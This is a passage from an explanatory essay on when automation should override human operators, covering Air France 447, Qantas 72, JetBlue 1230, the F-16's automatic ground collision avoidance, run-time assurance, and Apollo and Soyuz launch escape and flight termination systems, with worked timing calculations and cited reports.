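According to the BEA, an A330 flying at Mach 0.8 at cruising height is only about 1.5° below the angle of attack that triggers the stall warning, a margin equivalent to about 40 knots. The pilots had no display of the angle of attack. A mark on the speed scale normally shows the speed at which the stall warning will start, but it disappears when the flight control computers reject the speed data.

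The stall warning consists of a synthetic voice repeating "stall", a chirping noise and a light. It sounded briefly twice at the start, then continuously for 54 seconds. The airframe probably began to shake two seconds after the continuous warning started, and within another four seconds the shaking had reached a level that test pilots considered a deterrent to going further. The flying pilot kept pulling back, and the angle of attack passed 40°.

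Then the warning stopped, although the aircraft was more deeply stalled than ever. The small vanes that measure angle of attack need a strong airflow, so the computers prevent false alarms by discarding the vanes' readings when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. At such a steep angle, air no longer flowed properly into the speed probes, and the measured speeds fell to a level that had seemed impossible in flight.

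As a result, the stall warning could return just as a pilot began to correct the stall. When the flying pilot pushed the nose down about half a minute later, the speed readings became valid and the warning sounded again. A pilot who judged his last action by the warning would have concluded that pushing the nose down was wrong.

The crew had not responded correctly during the 54 seconds when the alarm was working as intended, so its logic alone does not explain the accident. The logic may have mattered more for the captain, who entered the cockpit just as the alarm, the clearest clue to the stall, stopped.

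### How long they could still have recovered

For the first 46 seconds, the crew needed only to hold a sensible pitch and thrust. They came close when the monitoring pilot noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent, and the flying pilot lowered the nose to about 6°, with the angle of attack just under 5°. If the flying pilot had promptly pushed the stick forward when the continuous stall warning began, the aircraft would probably have lost a few thousand feet at most.

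After the aircraft had fully stalled, recovery would have required a manoeuvre that felt extreme. In the last recorded second, the aircraft was descending at about 108 knots and moving forwards over the sea at 107 knots. It was therefore falling at an angle of about 45°, while its nose pointed 16° above the horizon. Ignoring wind, the air was meeting the wing at about 61°. To reduce that angle to below 10°, the crew would have had to point the nose about 35° below the horizon and wait for the speed to build.

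By a rough calculation, accelerating from 150 to 315 knots in a dive takes about 3,400 ft if drag is ignored, and levelling out at 1.5 g takes nearly 2,800 ft more. At this rate of descent, every ten seconds spent lowering the nose uses another 1,800 ft. With some allowance for drag, recovery probably had to begin by around 10,000 ft, which would make the time available nearly three and a half minutes.

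The figure could easily be wrong by several thousand feet, because manufacturers don't normally test airliners at such angles and the horizontal stabiliser, which had tilted from 3° to 13° nose-up, would have had to move back. But even after more than two minutes, pushing the stick forward still reduced the angle of attack.

### Three pilots without a common picture

Unlike the BlueCruise drivers, who had time but were not watching, these pilots were watching closely, but their instruments gave them fragments of information that were hard to fit together. A screen listed the systems that had dropped out, seven lines at a time, and the monitoring pilot read the messages aloud in no clear order. BEA found that the crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it or diagnosed the stall.

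Some of the information on the crew's displays was misleading. The flight director, a pair of crossbars on the main display, shows a pilot how to move the stick to follow a chosen path. The bars vanished when the airspeed readings disagreed and reappeared whenever two of them matched. The procedure required the crew to switch the flight director off, but nobody did. When the bars reappeared, the system took the aircraft's current rate of climb as its target, first 6,000 ft per minute and later 1,400. The bars directed the pilot to climb at the second rate during almost the whole 54 seconds of stall warning. The recorders cannot show whether the flying pilot was following them.

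He may also have feared going too fast. Pilots learn that excessive speed can damage an aircraft, and some learn to associate shaking with high speed. The thrust levers were at idle just under two minutes after the disconnection, which fits that fear but doesn't prove it.

The crew did not share what they understood of the situation. At one point the monitoring pilot took control, and the flying pilot took it back almost at once without saying so. Near the end both were moving their sticks at the same time. Airbus side-sticks are not mechanically linked, unlike the control columns of a 737, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. The captain had missed the climb and had to work out the problem from two confused colleagues and intermittent displays.

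Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and landed safely, which suggests the situation was manageable. BEA asked how likely a different crew would have been to respond the same way, because the answer determines what needs fixing. If this crew was unusually weak, better selection and checking might be enough. But both copilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months, so the airline's records gave little reason to expect them to fail.

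### Startle and surprise

People often use "startle" and "surprise" interchangeably, but the words describe different reactions. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, treat startle as a fast physical reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a bang. The muscles tense and the heart speeds up. Surprise occurs when events don't match a person's expectations and they must find a new explanation. It can occur without a loud noise and last as long as the explanation is missing.

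The distinction affects how much time an override needs, because a designer can allow a few seconds for startle to fade, but surprise has no such limit. BEA likewise says that a pilot acts on a mental picture of the situation, and that taking that picture apart and rebuilding it is slow and uses a lot of attention. On flight 447, the autopilot's disconnection alarm may have startled the flying pilot into his first pull, but startle fades too quickly to explain the four minutes that followed.

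Simulator experiments support the idea that surprise impairs responses that pilots know well. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), whose results are also relevant to the 737 MAX, tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots responded appropriately and in much the same way when emergencies such as a stall came in the familiar form used in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly.

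In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman and colleagues had 20 airline pilots recover from a stall in a moving simulator, once when they expected it and once when they didn't. When surprised, the pilots had more trouble following the recovery steps they had practised.

Both samples are small. As in the driving experiments, the participants also knew they were safe and probably expected trouble, which would tend to make the measured effect too small. The experiments are a poor guide to how many seconds surprise adds in a real cockpit, but they show that passing a scheduled test is weak evidence that a pilot can perform the same manoeuvre when surprised.

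### Do pilots forget how to fly?

The flight 447 crew had little recent practice at flying by hand. In the previous thirty days, the flying pilot had logged 61 hours, with two take-offs and one landing. The monitoring pilot had logged 39 hours, with two take-offs and two landings. On long flights the autopilot does nearly all the flying between take-off and landing, and pilots almost never hand-fly at 35,000 ft, where the air is thin and the controls respond differently.

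In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) measured the effect of this kind of work by having 126 airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots kept to the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Differences in practice are the obvious explanation, though the study compared different pilots at one time and didn't track whether anyone's skills declined.

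Losing precise handling may matter less than losing the thinking skills needed to fly without automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots through routine and unusual flights while varying how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse at these tasks.

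That matches flight 447 better than a loss of handling skill alone. The flying pilot got the roll under control and briefly brought the nose down, but he and his colleagues failed to recognise what was wrong.

Practice helps, but the kind of practice matters. Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) trained two groups of ten pilots to handle the same control failures, one group in a predictable order and the other in varied, unpredictable scenarios. The second group identified failures more slowly during training but did better in a surprise test afterwards, so judging the two courses by performance in training would have favoured the less effective one.

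Since March 2019, US regulators have required airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls. Earlier training usually stopped at the first warning of a stall. It is hard to establish whether the change has prevented accidents, because accidents like that of flight 447 are so rare.

### Qantas 72: a false reading and two sudden drops

On 7 October 2008, eight months before the Air France accident, another A330 developed a fault at cruising height but landed safely. Qantas flight 72 was at 37,000 ft off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending brief, wildly wrong values. Two minutes later, the flight control computers reacted to false angle-of-attack readings by pitching the aircraft down, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report.

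The computers were designed to reject such readings. If one sensor's value jumped, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But they could accept a second jump if it arrived just as that period ended. The computers then treated a level aircraft as close to a stall. As with MCAS, bad data from a single source caused the computers to push the nose down, but here the command lasted less than two seconds.

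The autopilot had already disconnected and the captain was flying by hand. He pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not seem to respond at first, and it had lost about 650 ft by the time it did. A second, milder pitch-down less than three minutes later cost about 400 ft. The crew were getting a stream of mostly false warnings and could not know whether the aircraft would pitch down again, so they diverted to Learmonth, the nearest suitable airfield.

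The automation caused the upset, and the captain's quick pull helped limit it. The false command also ended by itself, and at 37,000 ft the aircraft could lose 650 ft without coming near the ground. The sky was clear enough for the captain to see which way the aircraft was pointing, so he could tell that the nose should come up without understanding the fault.

The fault injured 119 people, according to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011). Height gave the pilots time to save the aircraft, but someone standing in the aisle hit the ceiling before anyone could respond. Within a second or two, it was too late to prevent those injuries. Seat belts did protect passengers. The ATSB found that at least 60 seated passengers had theirs unfastened, and that they were hurt more often and more seriously than those who were strapped in.

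### JetBlue 1230 and the recall of 6,000 aircraft

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down by itself in smooth air at 35,000 ft and lost about 100 ft. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to the NTSB text reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search site. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* records that the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it.

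The roles were different from those on the other two flights.

| | Air France 447 | Qantas 72 | JetBlue 1230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height lost | All of it, after a climb to 38,000 ft | About 650 ft, then 400 ft | About 100 ft |
| Duration | 4 min 23 s | Seconds each time | 4 to 5 s |
| Casualties | 228 killed | 119 injured | 22 injured |
| Automation | Disconnected and removed the stall protection | Pitched the aircraft down | One computer pitched it down; the autopilot corrected it |
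| Crew | Stalled the aircraft and did not recognise it | Pulled up and diverted | Diverted to Tampa |

The autopilot stayed on throughout the JetBlue event, so the crew contributed mainly by deciding to land early. That was sensible, since people on board were injured and the crew had no explanation for what had happened. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that the airline traced the fault to one of the two elevator and aileron computers, which translate commands into movements of the control surfaces.

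Four weeks later Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. The problem affected computers running a particular software version. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to replace or modify these computers before the next flight, allowing only short positioning flights without passengers. The FAA issued the US order the same day and later published it as a formal rule in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). Around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Airbus said fewer than 100 were still waiting for the fix by 1 December.

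The cause is still in dispute. Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's maker, Thales. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, their lawyers point out that the French investigators mentioned a switchover between computers but not radiation. The two accounts are compatible, because corrupted data in a computer could have triggered a switchover. The French notice was also a preliminary summary of what the US authorities had told the investigators. The NTSB's preliminary report says only that the software's design may have contributed.

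EASA (2026) warns that the fault behind the 100 ft drop could, in the worst case, move the elevators far enough to exceed the strength of the airframe. Having 35,000 ft of height would not help the pilots then, however quickly they reacted, so thousands of aircraft were ordered to stay on the ground until the fault was removed.

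## Automatic ground collision avoidance: the machine overrides the pilot

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 fighter over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g, a force that drains blood from the brain. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), software that takes control when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, then rolled the wings level, pulled up and gave control back.

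Warnings had not woken the student. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how his instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover, at 12,500 ft, 11,000 ft and 9,000 ft. The aircraft was losing more than 900 ft per second on average, so the calls came within about four seconds. A cockpit voice called "altitude" near 11,000 ft and "pull up" at around 8,000 ft. Auto GCAS acted at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

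### How the system decides

Auto GCAS calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and takes over when that path would no longer clear the ground. It does not react to a steep descent alone, because fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose.

Skoog's *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (2009), written for NASA, describes how the system works. It needs no extra sensors. The software scans a stored terrain map around the aircraft's likely path, divides it into bands by distance and keeps the highest point in each band. It then predicts the recovery: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a straight climb. The prediction accounts for the aircraft's weight, configuration and available thrust. If the predicted path comes within a safety margin of the terrain profile, the autopilot flies the recovery.

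For a straight dive over flat ground, the calculation reduces to

**time left = (height − margin − height lost in the recovery) ÷ rate of descent**

An aircraft pulling out of a dive at 5 g and constant speed *V* loses a height of (*V*²/*g*) × ln((5 − cos γ)/4), where γ is the dive angle. The table applies this formula to an aircraft at 450 knots and adds one second for the delay and the roll.

| Dive angle | Height lost in the recovery | Height lost in each second of waiting |
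|---|---|---|
| 5° | 80 ft | 70 ft |
| 20° | 530 ft | 260 ft |
| 45° | 1,800 ft | 540 ft |
| 90° | 4,800 ft | 760 ft |

A trigger at a fixed height of 1,000 ft would be too late in a 45° dive and needlessly early in a 5° descent. Skoog therefore argues for measuring in time rather than distance.

### The manoeuvre, and how far a pilot can resist it

The F-16's system always flies the same recovery manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots, who liked the manoeuvre because it matched their training. The pilots also valued two arrowheads on the head-up display that move towards each other as a recovery approaches, so that it does not surprise them.

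A pilot can interrupt a recovery, switch the system off or, if disoriented but conscious, start a recovery by hand. The developers found it harder to decide what should happen if the pilot moves the stick during a recovery. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, they first let the pilot override the autopilot at any time, then changed their minds after testing. An override lasting 0.3 seconds could lose hundreds of feet of altitude. In the 45° dive above, pausing the recovery for that long loses about 160 ft, and pushing the stick the wrong way loses more because the autopilot then has to undo the push. This is a good reason to make cancelling a deliberate act, so that a disoriented pilot doesn't do it by accident.

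### When would the pilot have pulled up?

A nuisance activation interrupts a pilot who has the situation under control. It can ruin an attack or a low-level flight, and it affects whether pilots keep the system on. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) reported that pilots quickly learned to ignore earlier ground warnings or turn them off. Hobbs and colleagues recount one pilot's prediction that a single false recovery would make pilots switch off Auto GCAS. The designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the mission.

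Having the system act later avoids nuisance activations, but leaves less room for errors in the map, the navigation or the autopilot. To find out how late it must act to avoid nuisance activations, researchers in a 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and start a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated the recovery's timing and their own anxiety, which helped to show whether they had acted earlier or later than they intended.

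The study led to a threshold set 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a recovery would clear the ground. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so a pilot who is still diving probably isn't in control. Lyons and colleagues call this 1.5-second interval the "nuisance budget". The study measured when pilots chose to act, and a recovery was still possible after that, although Aviation Today (2018) describes 1.5 seconds as the last point at which an aware pilot could prevent a crash.

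The safety margin has to fit within this time. At 450 knots, an aircraft loses 1,140 ft of height in 1.5 seconds in a vertical dive, but only about 100 ft in a 5° descent. When a pilot flies low over hills, the margin must therefore be very small to avoid nuisance activations. Auto GCAS has a second setting for this kind of flying, with smaller margins and less protection.

A takeover request in a car has to come early enough for the slowest drivers, whereas this threshold has to be late enough not to interrupt the boldest pilots. A pilot who would have chosen to wait until one second was left may get an unwanted climb, but the system rescues one who reacts slowly. Pilots in a planned test knew where the ground was and had no target to hit, so in combat some might pull up later than the 1.5-second figure suggests.

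By 2009 a research F-16 had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries in tests with over 40 evaluation pilots, according to Skoog, and the system had saved it from a real crash in 1995. In the next round of tests, crews were to start with at least four seconds left, then work down to three, two and 1.5 seconds, stopping sooner if they became uncomfortable.

### The record so far

The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Neither page is dated, so the higher count may include a later save. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports that the system also saved three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in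 June 2020.

The system has done better than its backers expected. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) cites a projection that the system would save nine pilots and 11 aircraft over the F-16's remaining life. Skoog told AOPA, the American aircraft owners' association, that pilots initially resisted the idea but changed their minds within weeks of the system's introduction.

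Most of the saves credited to Auto GCAS are probably genuine, because the system is meant to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remains. An unconscious pilot would have had to wake, understand the situation and pull up in that time. Claims about accidents that did not happen are usually hard to check, because the person might have recovered anyway. In December 2025, for example, a Taiwanese F-16 pilot passed out and his jet fell from 20,000 ft to 6,000 ft before a wingman's repeated calls woke him, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026).

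The laboratory's figures for overall benefit are less certain. It attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents, which would prevent about 74% of all F-16 deaths. Lyons and colleagues describe the 98% as a design goal based on past accidents, so it is not a success rate in service. A list of saves does not give that rate either, because it leaves out crashes in which the system was off, unavailable or too late.

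The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling. It also stays inactive if the aircraft is too slow, its angle of attack is too high, or a subsystem it depends on has failed. These restrictions prevent dangerous manoeuvres but leave the pilot unprotected at those times. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes two F-16 pilots who died in separate crashes in late 2014, as the Air Force was starting to install Auto GCAS. One became disoriented and crashed into the Gulf of Mexico. The other lost his bearings on a landing approach and hit the ground, so the system might not have acted even if his aircraft had carried it.

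Older aircraft are harder to equip. Taiwan's F-16s have analogue flight controls, which need a partly digital upgrade before Auto GCAS can work. After one crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan's defence minister said that installation should begin by the end of the year and finish in 2027. A former instructor told NOWnews that the crash should not be blamed on the missing system, because Auto GCAS needs data from the mission computer and would not have worked if the computer had failed. The US Navy will also begin installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

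Pilots may also come to rely on the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could fly more aggressively because they believe it will always save them, or use the arrowheads to judge how low they can go. That would resemble the over-reliance in the BlueCruise crashes, except that Auto GCAS does not need the pilot's attention to work.

### Why not just warn the pilot?

Airliners rely on warnings to avoid collisions with other aircraft. Their warning system, TCAS II, tracks nearby aircraft and instructs the crew to climb or descend if one comes too close. On most airliners, a pilot then has to fly the manoeuvre. The designers assumed that the pilot would begin within five seconds of the first instruction and respond within two and a half seconds of any change to it.

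Suppose TCAS II calls for a climb at 1,500 ft per minute 25 seconds before two aircraft would meet. A pilot who starts after five seconds and pulls up gently, adding a quarter of a g, climbs about 460 ft in the time left. A pilot who starts after ten seconds climbs about 340 ft, which may still be enough, especially if the other aircraft descends. An unconscious pilot can't respond at all, and although airliners have a second pilot who can take over, many fighters have only one seat.

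A ground warning that allowed five seconds for a response would be of little use even to a conscious fighter pilot. In the 45° dive, it would have to sound 2,700 ft above the last point at which recovery is possible. An alert pilot would not want to pull up for another 3.5 seconds and would regard the warning as a nuisance. A warning late enough to avoid this would leave a confused pilot only 1.5 seconds to respond. Automation can wait that long because it needs no time to notice, understand or decide.

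### Run-time assurance

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor supervises a more complex controller and replaces its commands when they become dangerous. The complex controller may be a person, conventional software or a neural network. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) treats the F-16 pilot as a "black-box" controller, because the protection does not depend on predicting what the pilot will do. Emergency braking in cars and automatic launch escape on rockets follow the same principle.

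The monitor must act before the vehicle reaches the point of no return. In the lorry example, it could calculate where the driver's next command would put the car. If the distance left would still exceed the braking distance, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, it applies the brakes.

An aircraft's motion is usually too complicated for a formula like the one for braking distance, so the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre. It checks that the manoeuvre stays within the limits and ends in a state the vehicle can safely maintain, such as a stop for a car, a holding circle for an aeroplane or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. Auto GCAS, by contrast, returns control once the aircraft will clear the terrain, so a pilot who is still unconscious may soon need another recovery.

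The method can prevent the specified harm whatever the main controller does, but only if the vehicle starts in a recoverable state, the backup works from every such state, and the margin covers errors in the model of the vehicle. The monitor also needs correct information. A navigation fault could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the system checks its inputs and does not act if a supporting subsystem has failed. MCAS and the A330's stall protection on Qantas 72 were also meant to protect the aircraft, but false readings caused both to push the nose down.

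The monitor also has to be checked, so designers usually keep it and the backup simple enough to verify thoroughly, an approach the standards body ASTM has adopted for unmanned aircraft. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) relaxes this requirement for the backup by having the monitor check each sequence of commands the backup proposes. If a new sequence fails the check, the vehicle follows the last one that passed. In simulations with groups of F-16s, the method produced a safe collision avoidance system from a flawed controller and a flawed backup.

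Another version changes the main controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the vehicle safe. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies this to VISTA, a modified F-16 used for research. The approach should interrupt a pilot less abruptly than a full takeover, but it needs more computing and may be harder for the pilot to predict than one familiar manoeuvre.

Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller would be enough, because it adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for hackers. Protecting against several dangers at once is also difficult. A pull-up that avoids the ground could put the aircraft in another's path, so a combined system has to choose a manoeuvre that avoids both.

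## Rocket launches and Mars landings: no person can be in time

Auto GCAS activates only after the point at which an alert pilot would have pulled up. When a rocket is breaking up, there may be no time for a person to act first. Controllers on Earth can't override a Mars landing because of the distance. Even if they reacted instantly, their commands would normally arrive after the landing.

### Getting a capsule away from a failing rocket

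A launch escape system uses sensors to detect signs of failure, such as lost thrust or a rotation that the engines can't correct. The rocket that carried the first American astronauts into orbit used 13 measurements, according to *Evolution of Abort Management of Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2011). When a measurement passes its limit, the system normally shuts down the engines, releases the capsule and fires motors that carry it clear. Parachutes then lower the capsule to the ground. Apollo had its escape motor in a tower on top of the capsule, while SpaceX's Crew Dragon has escape engines in its sides.

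The capsule must be a safe distance away when the rocket explodes, and the distance it gains grows with the square of the time it has:

**distance = ½ × acceleration × time²**

Suppose the capsule accelerates away at 60 m/s² and the sensors detect the failure three seconds before an explosion. If the escape starts at once, the capsule is 270 m away when the rocket explodes. If an astronaut takes one second to respond, the distance is 120 m. If the astronaut takes 2.7 seconds, the average in the driving experiments, it is less than 3 m.

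### How Apollo divided the decision

The Saturn V, which launched Apollo crews towards the Moon, had an emergency detection system that responded to failures in two ways, according to IBM's *Apollo-Saturn Emergency Detection System Description* (1966). If a failure would quickly break up the rocket, the system started the escape itself. If the crew had time to judge the failure, the system displayed it and left the decision to them.

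| Failure | What started the escape |
|---|---|
| First stage turns faster than 3° per second in pitch or yaw (5° from about 20 seconds after lift-off), or 20° per second in roll | The system |
| Two of the five first-stage engines fall below 89% of their rated thrust | The system |
| One engine fails | The crew, if the mission rules called for it |
| An upper stage turns too fast | The crew, using a warning light and a separate instrument |
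| The rocket drifts slowly off course | The crew, usually after a warning from the ground |

A rocket turning at 5° per second turns another 13.5° in 2.7 seconds, even if the rotation gets no faster. At high speed in dense air, that turn puts a large sideways load on the rocket's long, thin structure. Boeing's *Saturn V Launch Vehicle Emergency Detection System Analysis, SA-504* (1969) found that in some cases the rocket would exceed its structural limits within half a second of the abort. Boeing therefore did not guarantee a safe escape even with automatic triggers.

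The automatic triggers were needed only for the first part of the flight. According to NASA's *Launch Escape Subsystem*, they operated until 100 seconds after lift-off, while under Boeing's analysis the crew could switch them off at 120 seconds and rely on manual aborts after that. By that time the air is thin, so a rocket can turn sharply without breaking up. None of the second-stage malfunctions that Boeing simulated caused a structural failure.

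For slow failures, the crew compared the rocket's speed and rate of climb with limits printed on a chart. Under one limit, they had to abort when the displayed free-fall time reached 100 seconds and was still decreasing, according to NASA (1969). Ground controllers would normally warn them by voice and switch on an abort light. Boeing wanted crews to rely heavily on the controllers in these cases, because the cockpit's attitude display was hard to read precisely and showed deviations even after malfunctions that did not require an abort.

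The designers also tried to prevent false alarms, which could end a good mission and expose the crew to a violent escape. An automatic abort required two of three sensing circuits to agree, and a manual abort required two indications from different sources. An engine warning light and a loss of acceleration that the crew could feel counted as two indications, but a warning light and a ground report based on the same sensor counted as one. MCAS, designed decades later, could push an airliner's nose down because of a single faulty sensor.

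Checking two cues takes time, so it is acceptable only for slow failures. Boeing advised against manually dropping the second stage early if it went out of control, because by the time anyone had recognised the need and reacted, the rocket might be turning too fast for the third stage to recover.

Apollo crews never had to use their launch abort plan (Tran et al., 2023, *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*). The case for this division of authority therefore rested on analysis and tests.

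### Soyuz MS-10, second by second

On 11 October 2018, a Soyuz rocket failed while carrying the Russian cosmonaut Aleksei Ovchinin and the American astronaut Nick Hague from Baikonur in Kazakhstan to the International Space Station.

The rocket had four boosters around a central core. When a booster separates, a valve near its nose opens and the escaping gas pushes the nose away from the core. On this rocket, the rod of a separation sensor had bent by almost 7° during assembly, so one valve stayed shut. The booster's nose struck the core and ruptured a fuel tank. Most of the timeline below comes from Zak's reconstruction in *Soyuz MS-10 makes emergency landing after a launch failure*. The information on the engine shutdown comes from an account by the Russian space official Krikalev in *Soyuz Investigators Home in on Booster Separation, Promise Conclusions Oct. 20*.

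| Seconds after lift-off | Event |
|---|---|
| 114.6 | The escape tower separates, as planned |
| 117.8 | The boosters separate, and one strikes the core |
| About 119 | The cabin jolts; the onboard computer shuts down the core's engines |
| About 122 | Escape motors pull the crew's section away |
| 160 | The capsule separates from that section and falls freely |
| About 160 | The crew select a ballistic descent, on mission control's advice |
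| 165 | A message from ground control mentions a booster failure |
| 1,181 | The capsule lands |

The escape tower was already gone, but the cover around the spacecraft carried four smaller solid-fuel motors for this part of the flight. A deviation of more than 7° triggered the escape command, which fired two of the motors, and the other two followed 0.32 seconds later.

About four seconds passed between the booster separation and the escape, or five according to a Russian official who put the escape at 123 seconds. According to The Space Review, Hague said that everything from the separation to the rescue took "a quarter-second". That doesn't fit the timeline, though it is close to the interval between the two pairs of motors.

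Part of the delay was deliberate, because booster separation shakes even a healthy rocket and the system waits six seconds for the core to steady before it can trigger an escape. A wait starting at 117.8 seconds would end at 123.8, later than either reported escape time, so it probably started slightly earlier or one of the figures is imprecise. The pause is less dangerous at about 50 km, where the air is very thin, than it would be lower down.

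The crew did not start the escape. Their only reported action was to select a ballistic descent about 38 seconds after the escape motors fired, when they were already clear of the rocket. In a ballistic descent, the capsule spins so that it produces no net lift and follows a steeper path. The crew experienced about 6.7 g. Investigators found no fault with the crew or the escape system, according to AVweb's *Abnormal Booster Separation At Fault For Soyuz Launch Failure*.

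The machine responded to the failure before people on the ground understood it. The message about the booster came 43 seconds after the escape, and the Russian space agency kept tweeting routine milestones for the nine minutes a normal launch takes, including a successful arrival in orbit.

An inspection before launch might have prevented the Soyuz MS-10 accident, since the inspector would have had hours to find the damage to the sensor rod. NASASpaceflight's *Soyuz MS-10 abort caused by sensor failure at booster separation* (2018) reports that Russian officials blamed an assembly error. A similar sensor fault had spoiled an uncrewed launch in 1986.

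### Who can abort a launch today

Modern crewed rockets follow the same pattern. The Atlas V that launches Boeing's Starliner capsule has a system that monitors the rocket and can trigger an abort by itself, according to *Commercial Crew Abort System Design Evolution and Validation* (2015). *Commercial Crew Launch Emergency Detection System* explains that the system covers only a list of failures that engineers have studied in advance and that would endanger the crew. The rocket sends a signal and the spacecraft carries out the escape.

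Crew Dragon can also abort automatically, but its astronauts can start the escape themselves with a handle. On Soyuz, ground controllers have traditionally held the manual abort command.

A manual command is worth keeping for failures the sensors miss. In September 1983, a Soyuz rocket caught fire on its launch pad with two cosmonauts on board, and the flames burned through cables the automatic system needed. Controllers fired the escape system by radio, and the rocket exploded seconds later. They succeeded because the fire developed slowly enough for people to see it, agree on a response and send the command. They would not have had time to do this if the rocket had been breaking up in flight.

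### Destroying a rocket that goes off course

A rocket can also endanger people on the ground. Traditionally, a safety officer watched its track and sent a radio command to destroy it if it strayed. The officer relied mainly on the predicted impact point, which is where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment.

Much of the time went on finding out where the rocket was heading. The National Academies explain that the tracking system typically needed several seconds of data to estimate the rocket's speed, so a sudden turn took time to show up. Small errors in the impact point mattered little because the debris would spread over thousands of feet. Allowing for the time to send a command, the officer had about 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, according to Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*. A hurried decision could destroy a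 rocket unnecessarily.

An autonomous flight termination system makes this decision on board the rocket. It calculates the rocket's position from satellite navigation and motion sensors, checks it against rules people wrote before launch, and ends the flight if the rocket breaks one. NASA's *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)* (2019) estimates that removing the officer saves 3 to 5 seconds. A rocket moving at 2 km/s covers 6 to 10 km in that time, so the permitted corridor can be wider without exposing more people to debris.

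NASA required the system to be 0.999 reliable at 95% confidence. Engineers would need about 3,000 successful trials in a row to demonstrate that by testing alone, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is just under 5%, and they can't fly that many. Before relying on the system, developers flew it on four Electron rockets in "shadow mode", which let them check its decisions without letting it destroy anything.

SpaceX first used an autonomous termination system on a Falcon 9 in February 2017, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System*. Mobility Engineering reported that US federal launch sites would require the technology from 2025. People still decide whether the area is clear and the weather acceptable, and they check that the rocket has the right rules loaded.

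Flight termination rules are more complicated for crewed rockets, because the capsule must get clear before the charges go off. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that the agency must add crew-safety requirements to software originally intended for uncrewed flights.

A fast decision also doesn't help if the rocket is slow to break up. On the first flight of SpaceX's Starship in 2023, the rocket exploded about 40 seconds after its termination system activated, as Elon Musk acknowledged in remarks reported in *Termination shock* (O'Callaghan, 2023). That delay was in the machine, and it was far longer than the few seconds that automation saves by replacing the officer.

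### Mars is too far away

Mars is about 55 to 401 million km from Earth. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, roughly 300,000 km/s, so they take 3 to 22 minutes to arrive. A landing takes about seven minutes from the top of the atmosphere to the ground.

An override from Earth needs a signal in each direction. The rescue condition from the lorry example becomes

**2 × signal delay + response time + machine lag < time available**

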